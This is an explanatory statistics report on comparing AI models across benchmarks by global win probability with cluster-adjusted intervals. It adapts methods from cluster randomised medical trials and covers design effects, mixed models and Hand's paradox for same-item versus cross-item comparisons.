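# Comparing AI models across benchmarks by win probability, with intervals adjusted for clustered test items

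## What is a win probability, and why use one to compare AI models?

In statistics, a win probability is the chance that one competitor does better than another in a single comparison, with a tie counting as half a win. Medical researchers use it to compare treatments. It could also be used to compare AI models, which developers and testers mostly rank by averaging their scores on standard tests. A *global win probability* is a win probability averaged over several tests, and a *cluster-adjusted interval* is a margin of error that allows for test questions sharing a source. The question is whether a reader learns more, or learns it more reliably, from these two together than from averaged scores.

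### Benchmarks and their averages

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, and a rule for marking the answers. HLE-Diamond, a benchmark of hard exam-style questions, has 1,000 items. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, each a job that the model must carry out by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and publishes a ranking, gives both figures in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

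Testers usually summarize a model's results by averaging its scores within each benchmark, then averaging those means across benchmarks. In this report, *averaged score* always means the result of this calculation. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses this score, so every benchmark counts equally. Some testers give benchmarks different weights. For example, the main index of Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks, each worth between 5% and 15% of the total.

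An average of accuracies is easy to interpret. An average of 70% means that the model gets about seven items in ten right, give or take differences between the benchmarks. An average of different kinds of scores is harder to interpret. In the Artificial Analysis index, some scores are the share of tasks passed, some depend on a rubric (a list of criteria that the answer must meet), and one goes up when the model invents fewer false answers. Another, for office work, is an Elo rating, as used in chess, which the firm derives from head-to-head comparisons. To include it in the average, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A model that gains 100 Elo points therefore gains 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which at a weight of 15% adds 0.75 points on the 100-point index. To gain the same 0.75 points on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, a model needs 75 more correct answers out of 1,000.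 These two gains count equally only because of the divisor and the weights.

Even two percentages may not measure the same thing. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on a multiple-choice test when the marking program extracted the chosen option from the model's written answer, and 86.6% when it used the probabilities the model assigned to the options.

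Running times are even harder to compare. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 32 working scientific programs to speed up. By the average share of running time saved, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 67.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 59.4%. By the geometric mean of the speedups (multiply all 32 together and take the 32nd root), Opus came first, at 3.94 times faster against Sonnet's 3.83. The order changes because the two averages weight large speedups differently. Going from twice as fast to four times as fast adds 25 points to a task's score on the first measure, and going from ten times to twenty times adds only 5, while the geometric mean treats both as a doubling. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a similar benchmark, uses a third average, the harmonic mean, and has to set a minimum for each result so that a few values near zero do not dominate. All of these choices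 are defensible, but they can change which model ranks first.

### Counting wins instead

A win probability avoids the units by asking only who did better. For two models A and B,

win probability = P(A scores higher) + 0.5 × P(A and B tie).

A value of 0.5 means no difference, 1 means that A always wins, and 0 means that it never does. Take five items with marks out of ten:

| Item | A's mark | B's mark | Result for A | Win fraction |
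|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | win | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | tie | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | win | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | loss | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | win | 1 |

The last column adds up to 3.5, and 3.5 divided by 5 gives an estimated win probability of 0.70 for A. Yet B has the higher mean mark, 6.8 against 6.4, because A did so badly on item 4. The win probability reflects only how often one model did better, whereas the mean takes into account how much better it did. Someone who has to deal with the consequences of an occasional very bad answer may well prefer the mean.

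The table compares A's and B's answers to the same item. Medical trials usually cannot do this because no patient is in both treatment groups, so they compare each treated patient with every untreated one. Comparing the ten marks above that way, over all 25 possible pairs, gives a win probability of 0.54 instead of 0.70. A win probability therefore needs a statement of what was compared, and here a model wins by giving the better answer to the same item.

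Win probability suits mixed benchmarks because it depends only on the order of the results. Fang, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference with win statistics in cluster-randomized trials with hierarchical composite outcomes*, point out that rescaling the results cannot change a win if it preserves their order. If A's program finishes before B's, A wins, whether the benchmark records seconds, seconds saved or a speedup. (A scoring rule that gives two different times the same mark does change the result, because it turns a win into a tie.) Each benchmark therefore yields the same kind of number, which makes averaging less arbitrary. Suppose that A's win probability is 0.70 on a benchmark with rubric marks, 0.52 on one with right-or-wrong answers and 0.46 on one with running times. With equal weights, the global win probability is 0.56. Whoever combines the benchmarks must still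 choose the weights, but does not have to decide how many seconds equal one rubric mark.

A win probability can also be easier to understand than a difference in scores, at least in medicine. Zdunek, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for Addressing Missing Patient-Reported Outcome Data in Longitudinal Clinical Trials*, reanalysed a trial in which 245 kidney patients had dialysis either six times or three times a week. After a year, the patients on frequent dialysis scored about 3 points higher on a questionnaire about physical health, which means little to anyone who does not know the questionnaire. The win probability was 0.59, which means that if you pick one patient at random from each group, the one on frequent dialysis will have the better score about 59% of the time.

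### How far to trust the figure

An estimate of 0.70 from five items is unreliable. To measure how unreliable, we need to assume something about what the five items represent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, most of them unwritten. This is an idealisation, because benchmark builders seldom draw items at random. But it fits what users want to know, which is how a model will do on tasks of this type rather than on these particular 1,000 items.

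A different draw of items would have given a somewhat different figure. The *standard error* measures how much the figure typically varies between draws. For unrelated items, it equals the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items. A 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*).

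A win probability from same-item comparisons is the mean of a column of ones, halves and zeros, so the same formula works. For the five items above, the standard error is 0.20 and the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.09. That interval includes both "B is clearly better" and "A always wins". Its upper end is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1, which is a sign that the formula needs more than five items. With 66 items, won, tied and lost in about the same proportions, the interval is roughly 0.60 to 0.80. With 1,000 items, it is 0.675 to 0.725. In the dialysis trial, the interval around 0.59 ran from 0.52 to 0.65. It excludes 0.5, so it is evidence of a real difference, though possibly a small one.

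### Items that share a source

These calculations assume that the items are unrelated, which is often false. Reading tests are the standard example. DROP, a reading benchmark that Miller discusses, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or about sixteen per passage. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so each further wrong answer adds less information than the one before. A group of items with a common source, like the questions on one passage, is called a *cluster*.

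The *intracluster correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 when two results from the same passage are no more alike than two from different passages, and 1 when all results from the same passage are identical. When ρ is 1, asking more than one question about a passage adds no information.

From ρ follows the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate (the variance is the square of the standard error). Suppose that there are n items in clusters of m, that each item's result has variance σ², and that any two results from one cluster have covariance ρσ². The variance of the sum of all results is nσ² for the items taken singly, plus ρσ² for each item paired with each of its m − 1 companions. In total that comes to nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Without clustering it would have been just nσ², so

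design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A benchmark of 1,000 such items therefore gives as much information as about 526 unrelated items (1,000 / 1.9). The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.38, which widens the interval from 0.675–0.725 to a cluster-adjusted interval of 0.666–0.734.

The correction is modest in this case, but it grows quickly with cluster size. With ten passages of a hundred questions each and ρ still at 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 items are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Cluster size also matters when extending a benchmark. If a benchmark has a hundred passages with ten questions each, adding ten questions to every passage would raise the equivalent number of independent items from 526 to about 690. Adding a hundred new passages with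 ten questions each would raise it to about 1,053, with the same number of new questions.

The simple formula assumes that the same correlation, ρ, holds in every cluster. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, observes that some passages may have highly redundant questions and others not, in which case a single value is only a pooled approximation. For a win probability, ρ should measure how similar the win fractions are within a cluster, not how similar the raw scores are. If a passage is hard for both models, both will score low on all its questions, but the same model will not necessarily win every question. The size of the clustering effect in real benchmarks has to be measured. In Miller's measurements on ordinary scores, accounting for clustering tripled one standard error.

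### A method from medicine, so far unused on benchmarks

The combination of win probability, averaging and cluster adjustment comes from cluster randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole clinics, schools or villages to a treatment instead of individual people. Patients of one clinic tend to resemble each other, much as questions on one passage do. In *Rank-based estimators of global treatment effects for cluster randomized trials*, Davies Smith, Jairath and Zou (2024) defined the global win probability for trials that measure several health outcomes, and showed how to estimate it with standard software. Health outcomes in their trials correspond to benchmarks here, and clinics to passages. The win probability itself is much older. Davies Smith and colleagues count more than a dozen names for it, and readers may know it as the Mann–Whitney statistic or the area under the ROC curve.

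As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied this trial method to a set of AI benchmarks, although its parts exist separately. Agarwal and colleagues proposed an average "probability of improvement" for comparing learning algorithms over a set of tasks, such as video games. Their confidence intervals do not adjust for clusters. Mandujano Reyes models clusters of questions, but for mean scores rather than win probabilities. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting AI rankings, uses the same win probability, counting a tie as half a win, and resamples whole clusters of prompts. However, its intervals measure how well competing statistical models predict the outcomes of comparisons, not how far one AI model is ahead of another.

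The study closest to this approach is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 physicians compared answers from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool whose maker ran the survey and paid the physicians. The main set had 620 real questions from doctors. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points, with an interval of 18.4 to 30.8. Halving that difference and adding 0.5 gives a win probability of 0.62, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.65, against a rival picked at random from the other three. Feng and colleagues cite the work on wins in cluster randomised trials, but their clusters are repeated ratings of one question rather than different questions from one source. They also report a second set of questions, from the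 benchmark HealthBench, separately instead of averaging the two sets.

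## How does the method work in the medical trials it comes from?

A cluster randomised trial has two *arms*, one made up of clusters that get the new treatment and the other of clusters that get the usual one. Researchers measure every patient on one or more *endpoints*, which are health outcomes such as a pain score or survival. To get a global win probability, Davies Smith and colleagues replace each measurement with a win fraction, average each patient's fractions, and fit a standard regression model to the averages.

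### From measurements to win fractions

A patient's win fraction on one endpoint is the share of patients in the other arm who did worse, with ties counting half. One could compute it by comparing every treated patient with every control, but sorting is quicker. Rank all patients in the trial from worst to best, giving tied patients the average of the places they share. A patient's overall rank depends on how many people they beat in both arms together, and their rank within their own arm depends on how many they beat there. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the wins over the other arm:

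win fraction = (overall rank − rank within own arm) / size of the other arm.

Here is an invented trial with three treated patients (T) and four controls (C). The first endpoint is a mobility score out of ten, and the second is whether the patient has gone back to work.

| Patient | Score | Overall rank | Rank in own arm | Win fraction (score) | Back at work | Win fraction (work) | Average of the two |
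|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1.000 | no | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| T2 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.625 | yes | 0.750 | 0.688 |
| T3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.500 | yes | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| C1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 | yes | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| C2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.500 | yes | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| C3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.000 | no | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| C4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.000 | no | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Patient T2, for example, has an overall rank of 4.5 and a rank of 2 among the treated, so the win fraction is (4.5 − 2) / 4 = 0.625. Counting directly gives the same result, because T2 beat C3 and C4, tied with C2 and lost to C1.

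The last column holds each patient's *global win fraction*. Its mean is 0.646 among the treated and 0.354 among the controls. The two means add to 1 because every win for one arm is a loss for the other. The treated mean is the estimated global win probability, and it is also the average of the win probabilities on the two endpoints, 0.708 and 0.583. Researchers who care more about one endpoint can give it more weight in the average.

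The 65% is the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen control on a randomly chosen endpoint, counting a tie as half a win. It is not the chance that a treated patient is better off overall. Multiplying it by the number of endpoints gives the expected number that the treated patient wins, here about 1.3 out of 2.

Averaging within the patient also avoids having to estimate the correlations between endpoints separately. Endpoints tend to be correlated, since someone who can walk well is more likely to be back at work. For trials without clusters, Shu and Zou (2024), in *Sample size planning for estimating the global win probability*, estimate a separate win probability for each endpoint and then the covariance between every two of them. Five endpoints require ten covariances, and clustering would add more, because one patient's mobility may also be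 correlated with the return to work of another patient at the same clinic. Once each patient has a single number, the spread of those numbers already reflects all these correlations.

### The regression model

Davies Smith and colleagues then fit this model to the global win fractions:

global win fraction = β₀ + β × arm + cluster effect + individual remainder.

The arm is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, so β₀ is the mean for the controls and β is the difference between the two arms' means. The cluster effect is a random amount that all patients of one clinic share. Statisticians call this model a *linear mixed model* because it mixes fixed quantities with random ones.

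Write θ for the global win probability. The treated mean estimates θ and the control mean estimates 1 − θ, so β = θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, and therefore

θ = (β + 1) / 2.

In the invented trial (leaving out clusters), β is 0.646 − 0.354 = 0.292, and (0.292 + 1) / 2 gives back 0.646.

The model also estimates the intracluster correlation ρ, which is the share of the variance in win fractions that lies between clusters. A cluster of n patients gets a weight proportional to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is its number of patients divided by its design effect. A clinic with 100 patients counts ten times as much as a clinic with 10 when ρ is 0, about 2.4 times as much when ρ is 0.05, and the same when ρ is 1.

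### Why nobody halves the standard error

Davies Smith and colleagues use the standard error that the software prints for β, unchanged, as the standard error of θ. Halving it is an easy mistake to make, because θ is (β + 1) / 2. Their one-line reason for not halving it is that the two arms are independent.

A different set of treated patients would have changed the estimate of θ, and so would a different set of controls. Let V₁ be the variance due to the treated patients and V₀ the variance due to the controls. V₁ can be estimated from the treated patients' win fractions, and V₀ from the controls' win fractions. Because the two sets of patients are independent, the variance of the estimate is approximately V₁ + V₀.

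The software treats the win fractions as ordinary measurements on two unrelated groups. For such groups, the variance of the difference between the means is the sum of their variances, so the software reports V₁ + V₀ as the variance of β. But the two mean win fractions always add up to 1, so whenever one goes up by 0.01, the other goes down by 0.01 and β changes by 0.02. The reported figure is the correct variance for θ, and the true variance of β is four times as large.

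A simple case confirms this. Suppose each arm has n patients, with no difference between the arms, no clustering and no ties. The win fractions then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. This gives V₁ + V₀ = 1/(12n) + 1/(12n) = 1/(6n), the textbook variance of the Mann–Whitney statistic in large samples. Halving the standard error would make the intervals half as wide as they should be.

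The usual multiplier for a plain 95% interval around θ is 1.96. This is too small when there are few clusters, because the estimate of the standard error is unreliable. In that case, Davies Smith and colleagues replace it with a value from Student's t distribution, usually with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus two. For ten clusters, the multiplier is 2.31.

They also recommend a *logit interval*, especially when there are few clusters or the effect is large. It uses the logarithm of the odds, ln[θ / (1 − θ)], which can be any real number. The standard error on this scale is the ordinary one divided by θ(1 − θ). One computes the interval on this scale and converts its ends back to probabilities, so they always lie between 0 and 1. In the five-item example at the start of this report, where the plain interval extended above 1, the logit interval with a multiplier of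 1.96 is 0.27 to 0.94.

### Where the parts come from, and related measures

The oldest part of the method is a test that O'Brien published in 1984 for trials with several endpoints. It ranks all patients on each endpoint, adds up each patient's ranks and compares the two arms' mean rank sums with a t-test. The test works for endpoints on different scales, but the result is hard to interpret. In the invented trial, the mean rank sums differ by 2.04, which means little to a doctor. Davies Smith and colleagues show that this difference can be converted to the global win probability, θ, because it equals N × K × (θ − 0.5) for N patients and K endpoints. Here that is 7 × 2 × 0.146.

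In 1997 Obuchowski extended the win probability for a single endpoint to clustered data, in work on how well diagnostic tests distinguish sick people from healthy ones. In 2021 Zou showed that a mixed model fitted to win fractions estimates the win probability and its interval for a cluster trial with one endpoint. Davies Smith and colleagues combined this with O'Brien's idea of first reducing each patient's results to a single number. Yu, in *Nonparametric Methods for Analysis and Sizing of Cluster Randomization Trials*, extended Zou's method by using measurements taken before treatment to make the estimate more precise.

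Trial reports often express the same comparisons in other ways. The *win difference* is the share of comparisons the treatment wins minus the share it loses. The *win ratio* is the share won divided by the share lost, ignoring ties. The *win odds* are the win probability divided by one minus the win probability, so each side gets half of the ties. If the treatment wins 50% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 20%, the win probability is 0.60, the win difference 0.20, the win ratio 1.67 and the win odds 1.50. The win ratio can be large even when most comparisons are ties. With 5% wins, 3% losses and 92% ties, it is still 1.67, but the win odds fall to 1.04.

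Smith's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric Methods for the Analysis of Cluster Randomization Trials with Multiple Endpoints*, also develops a *prioritized* win probability, which ranks endpoints by importance instead of averaging over them. It compares two patients on the most important endpoint, such as survival, and goes on to the next only if they tie. *Confidence interval estimation for the win probability in cluster randomized trials* (2026) takes up this kind of comparison, again using win fractions. Fang and colleagues point out that the method does not cover patients whose follow-up ended before the event could happen, a common problem with survival data.

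### How well the intervals perform

Davies Smith and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated trials, where the true θ is known. They simulated each of 192 combinations of settings 5,000 times. Each trial had two endpoints, rated on five-point and seven-point scales, and 10, 20, 30 or 50 clusters of about 30 people. The true θ was 0.50, 0.56, 0.64 or 0.71, which by a common convention mean no effect, a small effect, a medium effect and a large effect. The simulations also varied the correlation between the endpoints, whether clusters were equal in size, and whether the treatment affected both endpoints equally.

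The 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.3% to 96.0% of trials, even with ten clusters. The logit version split the errors more evenly between intervals that were too high and too low. With ten clusters and a true θ of 0.71, the plain interval was entirely above the true value about twice as often as entirely below it. For the logit interval, that ratio was between 1.0 and 1.3.

*Power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect that exists, which here means that the interval excludes 0.5. With five clusters per arm, power was about 75% for θ = 0.64 but only about 20% for θ = 0.56. Detecting the smaller effect 80% of the time took about 25 clusters per arm. Correlation between the endpoints reduced power somewhat, because a second endpoint that mostly repeats the first adds little information. In one of Shu and Zou's designs for trials without clusters, which has three endpoints,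 a trial needs 286 patients when the correlation between endpoints is 0.75, but 150 when it is 0.15, to have the same chance of reaching a given precision.

These results are good, but they cover a fairly narrow range of trials. The intracluster correlations were 0.10 for one endpoint and 0.05 for the other throughout, which is realistic for primary care, where nearly all are below 0.10. Shao, Hamasaki and colleagues (2026) tested correlations up to 0.5 in *On Cluster Randomized Trials with the Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR) Endpoints*, using 10 to 20 clusters and a different formula for the standard error. (DOOR is another name for a win probability on ranked outcomes.) Their small-sample correction kept false positives near 5% in most settings, but not when whole clusters were assigned to one arm and the correlation was large. With few clusters and strong clustering, 95% intervals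 may therefore not have 95% coverage.

### An example: sex education in Scottish schools

Davies Smith and colleagues also apply the method to SHARE, a trial of a sex education course in which Scottish schools were the clusters. They use data from the 4,823 pupils with results on both endpoints, who came from 13 schools with the new course and 12 with the existing one. One endpoint was a knowledge score from −8 to 8, and the other was whether the pupil was sexually active during the follow-up, with "no" counting as the better result. Comparing every pupil in one group with every pupil in the other would take about 5.8 million comparisons per endpoint, which the rank formula avoids.

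The course improved knowledge a little, with a mean score of 4.75 against 4.10 and a win probability of 0.579. It made no visible difference to behaviour, as 27% of pupils were sexually active in each arm and the win probability was 0.501. Davies Smith and colleagues supposed that the investigators cared more about knowledge, and weighted it 0.7 against 0.3 for behaviour. This gave a global win probability of 0.552 (logit interval 0.517 to 0.587). Equal weights gave 0.537 (0.506 to 0.568).

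Both intervals exclude 0.5. All of the benefit was in knowledge, but someone who reads only the global figure, 0.552, might think that the course improved both outcomes slightly. Davies Smith and colleagues recommend always reporting the win probability on each endpoint as well.

Adjusting for clusters made the interval in this trial about three times as wide, even though the intracluster correlation of the global win fractions was only 0.037. With an average of 193 pupils per school, the design effect is about 1 + 192 × 0.037 = 8.1, so the 4,823 pupils provide about as much information as 595 unrelated ones. Without the adjustment, the standard error would have been about 0.006 instead of 0.017, and the interval would have been about 0.540 to 0.564.

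SHARE is also an example of not halving the standard error. The software gave β as 0.104 with a standard error of 0.017. The win difference equals β, but Davies Smith and colleagues correctly report its standard error as 0.034, twice the software's figure.

They define the global win odds as the average of the odds on the separate endpoints, but calculate them from the global win probability as 0.552 / 0.448 = 1.23. The two methods give different results when the odds differ between endpoints, and averaging the odds for knowledge and behaviour with the same weights gives about 1.26. The gap is small here, but it is a reason to average probabilities and convert to odds only at the end, if at all.

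### Trials with few clusters

Fang, Cao and Li (2025), in *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials*, derive how many clusters a trial needs. Their design effect depends on how much cluster sizes vary and on the *rank* intracluster correlation, which measures how alike two members of a cluster are in overall rank. For bell-shaped data, this is nearly the same as the ordinary correlation of the raw results. For example, an ordinary correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.096. The two were also close in SHARE, where the correlation for knowledge was 0.031 on the raw scores and 0.028 on the win fractions. Planners who know only the ordinary correlation can therefore often use it as a rough guide.

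Fang and colleagues compared six ways of testing for a difference. They simulated trials with 20 or 100 clusters, about 20 patients in each cluster, and two ranked outcomes, a fatal event and a non-fatal one. All six tests gave nearly the same results with 100 clusters, but their results differed more with 20. In the 20-cluster trials, the two most powerful tests of the win probability detected the effect about 27% of the time, but they also gave the most false positives when there was no effect.

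The *permutation test* was one of the two most reliable tests. If the treatment does nothing, it makes no difference which clusters received it. The test therefore randomly reassigns the labels "treated" and "control" among whole clusters and recalculates the win statistic, here 2,000 times. If few of the reshuffled results are as far from 0.5 as the real one, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The permutation test requires no formula for the standard error, but for win probabilities it had little advantage over the best test based on a standard error and a t distribution. Its power was 24.3%, against 23.9% for the t-based test, whose false-alarm rate was 4.8%, close to the intended 5%. The t distribution is essential here because the tests based on standard errors raised more false alarms when Fang and colleagues used the normal distribution instead.

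The comparison of six tests did not include the mixed model of Davies Smith and colleagues, so it does not show how that model would rank. It does support using a t distribution and, when there are few clusters, checking the result with a permutation test.

### Should large clusters count for more?

The win probability can also depend on whether every patient or every cluster counts equally. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Winning?*, show that the two weightings can lead to opposite conclusions. Their invented trial has four equally common types of cluster, with 1,000, 200, 20 and 20 patients. In the two larger types, the treatment raises the share of patients with the best outcome, from 30% to 50% in the largest. In the two smaller types, it lowers that share, from 50% to 25% in one and from 75% to 30% in the other. If every patient counts equally, the win difference is 0.259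 (a win probability of 0.63), and the treatment looks beneficial. If every cluster counts equally, the win difference is −0.042 (a win probability of 0.48), and the treatment looks slightly harmful.

Both answers are correct, but the first is about the average patient and the second is about the average clinic. Lee and colleagues suggest counting patients equally for outcomes such as mortality, and clusters equally for outcomes that describe what the cluster does, such as how a clinic prescribes. The distinction matters only if results or treatment effects vary with cluster size. In simulations where they did, with 100 clusters, the 95% intervals for the average patient contained the true value only 91% to 93% of the time, because a few large clusters had so much influence. The intervals for the average cluster contained it about 94% to 95% of the time.

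The mixed model weights patients almost equally when ρ is near 0 and clusters almost equally when ρ is near 1. If the effect depends on cluster size, the model therefore estimates something between the patient average and the cluster average that shifts with ρ, which is difficult to explain to a reader. Researchers in that position would do better to choose one of the two averages and compute it.

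### Comparisons inside a cluster

The comparisons so far are mainly between patients in different clusters, because everyone in a cluster gets the same treatment. Shao and colleagues also consider trials in which one cluster contains both treatments, such as those where a patient's left and right eyes get different lenses. These trials allow a *within-cluster* win probability, which compares only members of the same cluster. Whatever makes one cluster do better than another then affects both sides of the comparison equally.

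The two probabilities can differ even when the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's underlying health. In one set of simulations by Shao and colleagues, both were about 0.527 when clusters hardly differed. When the intracluster correlation was 0.5, the within-cluster probability was 0.525 and the between-cluster probability was 0.519. Large differences between clusters determine the results of more comparisons, leaving fewer that the treatment can change.

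Within-cluster comparisons can also be more precise. Shao and colleagues reanalysed a trial that compared two ways of handling the umbilical cord at birth in 1,524 newborns. Each of the ten hospitals used first one method and then the other. The within-cluster interval was 0.521 to 0.592, and the between-cluster interval was almost twice as wide, at 0.499 to 0.627. The result depends somewhat on how one weights the hospitals. Weighting them by number of newborns gave a within-cluster interval of 0.492 to 0.568, which includes 0.5. The trial's design resembles that of a benchmark, where both models answer questions about the same passage.

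### What the method assumes

The method of Davies Smith and colleagues rests on five assumptions about the data:

1. The two arms contain different people. This is why V₁ and V₀ can simply be added to get the variance of θ. Two AI models usually answer the same items, so on benchmarks this assumption normally fails.
2. Each cluster belongs to one arm only. The model compares clusters that got the treatment with other clusters that did not, whereas on a benchmark both models get every passage.
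3. Clusters are independent of one another. What happens in one clinic must not affect results in another. Benchmark passages could break this rule if, say, several came from the same book.
4. Every endpoint has a result for every person. Without this, one cannot average a patient's win fractions over all endpoints, and the SHARE analysis left out pupils with a missing result. Different benchmarks have different items, so no single item has a result on all of them.
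5. Any two results on an endpoint can be put in order, or count as a tie. They need not have meaningful units. Benchmark scores generally meet this condition, though the verdicts of judges may not.

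## What counts as a win when both models answer the same items?

Hand (1994) points out in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* that doctors usually want to know whether a future patient will do better on treatment A or B, but trials compare different patients. If people could take both treatments, and the first did not affect the response to the second, researchers could count how many did better on A.

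Benchmarks meet this condition. Both models can answer every item, and if the tester starts a fresh session each time, no answer affects another. The same scores then give two different win probabilities:

- The *same-item* win probability is the chance that A scores higher than B on one randomly chosen item, plus half the chance of a tie.
- The *cross-item* win probability is the chance that A's score on one randomly chosen item is higher than B's score on another, independently chosen item, again plus half the chance of a tie.

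Someone choosing a model for a task needs the same-item version. The cross-item version would suit someone who gives A one task and B another and wants to predict which will score higher, but few people need to do that. The trial method, which treats A's scores and B's scores as the two arms of a trial and applies the rank formula, estimates the cross-item version.

### Hand's paradox

The two versions can favour different models. Suppose A scores 2, 3 and 1 on three items, and B scores 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. The table shows all nine comparisons, with the same-item ones in bold.

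| | B on item 1: 1.1 | B on item 2: 2.1 | B on item 3: 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on item 1: 2 | **A wins** | B wins | B wins |
| A on item 2: 3 | A wins | **A wins** | B wins |
| A on item 3: 1 | B wins | B wins | **B wins** |

A wins two of the three same-item comparisons, a win probability of 0.67, but only three of the nine cross-item comparisons, a win probability of 0.33. B also has the higher mean, 2.1 against 2.0.

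Statisticians call this Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in a 1992 paper on comparing two treatments. Hand criticised the Wilcoxon test, a standard way to compare two groups by ranks, which in effect tests whether the cross-patient win probability is 0.5. It can therefore favour treatment A when most patients would do better on B.

A 2018 result by Fay and others, from work on the causal meaning of this test, helps to explain the paradox. *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) describes it in terms of each patient's position among all the outcomes. When all six scores from the three items are listed from lowest to highest, A's scores are in places 3, 5 and 1, and B's are in places 2, 4 and 6. A is one place ahead on each of the first two items and five places behind on the third, so on average it is one place behind. One place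 out of six is 0.167, which is how far the cross-item figure falls below 0.5. The cross-item figure therefore averages gains and losses measured in places, so one large loss can outweigh two small wins. It still can't replace the mean score. In the five-item example at the start of this report, the cross-item figure slightly favoured A, at 0.54, although B had the higher mean.

You can learn surprisingly little about the same-item win probability from the cross-item one. Greenland and colleagues give an example that applies directly to benchmarks. Model A scores 1, 3 and 5 on three items, and model B scores 2, 4 and 6, each in some order. A wins three of the nine cross-item comparisons whatever the order. If B is one mark ahead on every item, A's same-item win probability is 0. If instead A scores 3 where B scores 2, 5 where B scores 4, and 1 where B scores 6, it is 0.67. When both sets of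 scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two probabilities can favor different models whenever the cross-item one is between 0.17 and 0.83, a range that covers most comparisons worth making.

Confusing the two has led to mistakes, such as the one Greenland and colleagues corrected in a 2016 article by Demidenko. The article discussed a trial of a weight-loss drug in which patients on the drug ended up one pound lighter on average than those on placebo. A random patient on the drug was heavier than a random patient on placebo 48.6% of the time, and the article concluded that 48.6% of patients got worse on the drug. But if the drug took one pound off everyone, nobody got worse. People's weights differ by far more than a pound, so those differences decide most comparisons between two people.

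Differences in difficulty have the same effect on a benchmark. In a ten-item version of the last example, A scores 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and B scores one mark higher on each item. A loses on every item, but its cross-item win probability is 0.45. This is closer to 0.5 than it was with three items because the range of difficulty is wider, not because A is any better.

Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, object on related grounds to comparing everyone with everyone, because each patient's result then depends on who else is in the trial. In the table above, A's score of 2 on item 1 beats one of B's three scores. If we add a fourth item on which B scores 0, A's score beats two of four, although nothing about item 1 has changed. When the models are compared only on the same item, A wins item 1 in both cases.

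Even and Josse recommend comparing each patient with the most similar patient in the other arm. In their smallest example, a treatment helps four men and harms two women. The win probability is 4/9 when everyone is compared with everyone, and 2/3 when each patient is compared with a similar one. In CRASH-3, a trial of a brain injury drug with over 12,000 patients, comparing similar patients gave a statistically significant effect, but the usual comparison did not. A benchmark allows an even closer match, because both models get exactly the same item. Comparing answers to the same item is therefore the better default for choosing between models, and comparing across items is mainly a fallback for models that answered different items.

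### Right-or-wrong scores

On many benchmarks this choice makes no difference to the estimate. If every answer is either right or wrong, both versions equal

0.5 + (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / 2.

Let b be the share of items that only model A gets right and c the share that only model B gets right. The models tie on the remaining share, 1 − b − c. A tie counts as half a win, so A's win probability is b + 0.5 × (1 − b − c), which simplifies to 0.5 + (b − c)/2. Items that both models get right add equally to both accuracies, so b − c is also A's accuracy minus B's.

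In a cross-item comparison where A has accuracy p and B has accuracy q, A wins when its answer is right and B's is wrong, which has probability p(1 − q). They tie when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The win probability plus half the tie probability is 0.5 + (p − q)/2, the same as before.

The two versions agree because, with scores of 0 and 1, the result of a single comparison is 0.5 plus half the difference between the scores. The average difference depends only on the two models' average scores, however the scores are paired. Hand's paradox therefore cannot occur on such a benchmark. But the win probability also adds no information beyond the two accuracies, and it always ranks the models in the same order. If A gets 70% right and B 64%, the win probability is 0.5 plus half of 0.06, or 0.53.

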